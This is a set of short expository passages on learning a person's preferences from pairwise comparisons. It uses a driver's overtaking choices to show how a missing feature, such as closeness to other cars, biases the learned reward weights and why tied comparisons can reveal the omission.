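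Its internal features are ambiguous too. A reward of 3 × speed − discomfort is also

1 × (speed + discomfort) + 2 × (speed − discomfort)

so a network that learned these two mixtures would have weights of 1 and 2, neither of them negative, for a driver who dislikes discomfort. Someone would still have to decide which quantities count as separate concerns, which is the judgement that hand-picked features were supposed to supply.

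### Questions that the feature list cannot express

Suppose the researcher lists only speed and discomfort and asks the busy-motorway driver to imagine an overtake with a speed gain of 1 and a discomfort of 2. The driver has to fill in the rest of the scene and will probably imagine the usual traffic. They would then accept the overtake 27% of the time, as the mistaken weight of −2 on discomfort predicts. More questions of this kind would reinforce the mistake. No question phrased only in the listed features can show what a missing feature is or how much weight the person gives it.

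A recording contains more information than the features on the researcher's list. If two overtakes have the same speed gain and discomfort, but only one passes close to another car, the two-feature model predicts that a driver will choose each half the time. The busy-motorway driver, whose weight on closeness is −2, chooses the overtake on the empty road 88% of the time when closeness differs by 1. A consistent preference between runs that tie on every listed feature is therefore strong evidence that the list is missing a feature.

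The standard rule for choosing questions would never select this pair. Under the two-feature model, both answers are equally likely whatever the weights are, so the expected information from the answer is zero. The researcher has to include such pairs deliberately and vary what happens in them. If the driver shows no preference, that rules out only the differences that the recordings contained. If the driver does prefer one, the researcher still has to work out why, and could start by asking the driver an open question that doesn't mention the features.
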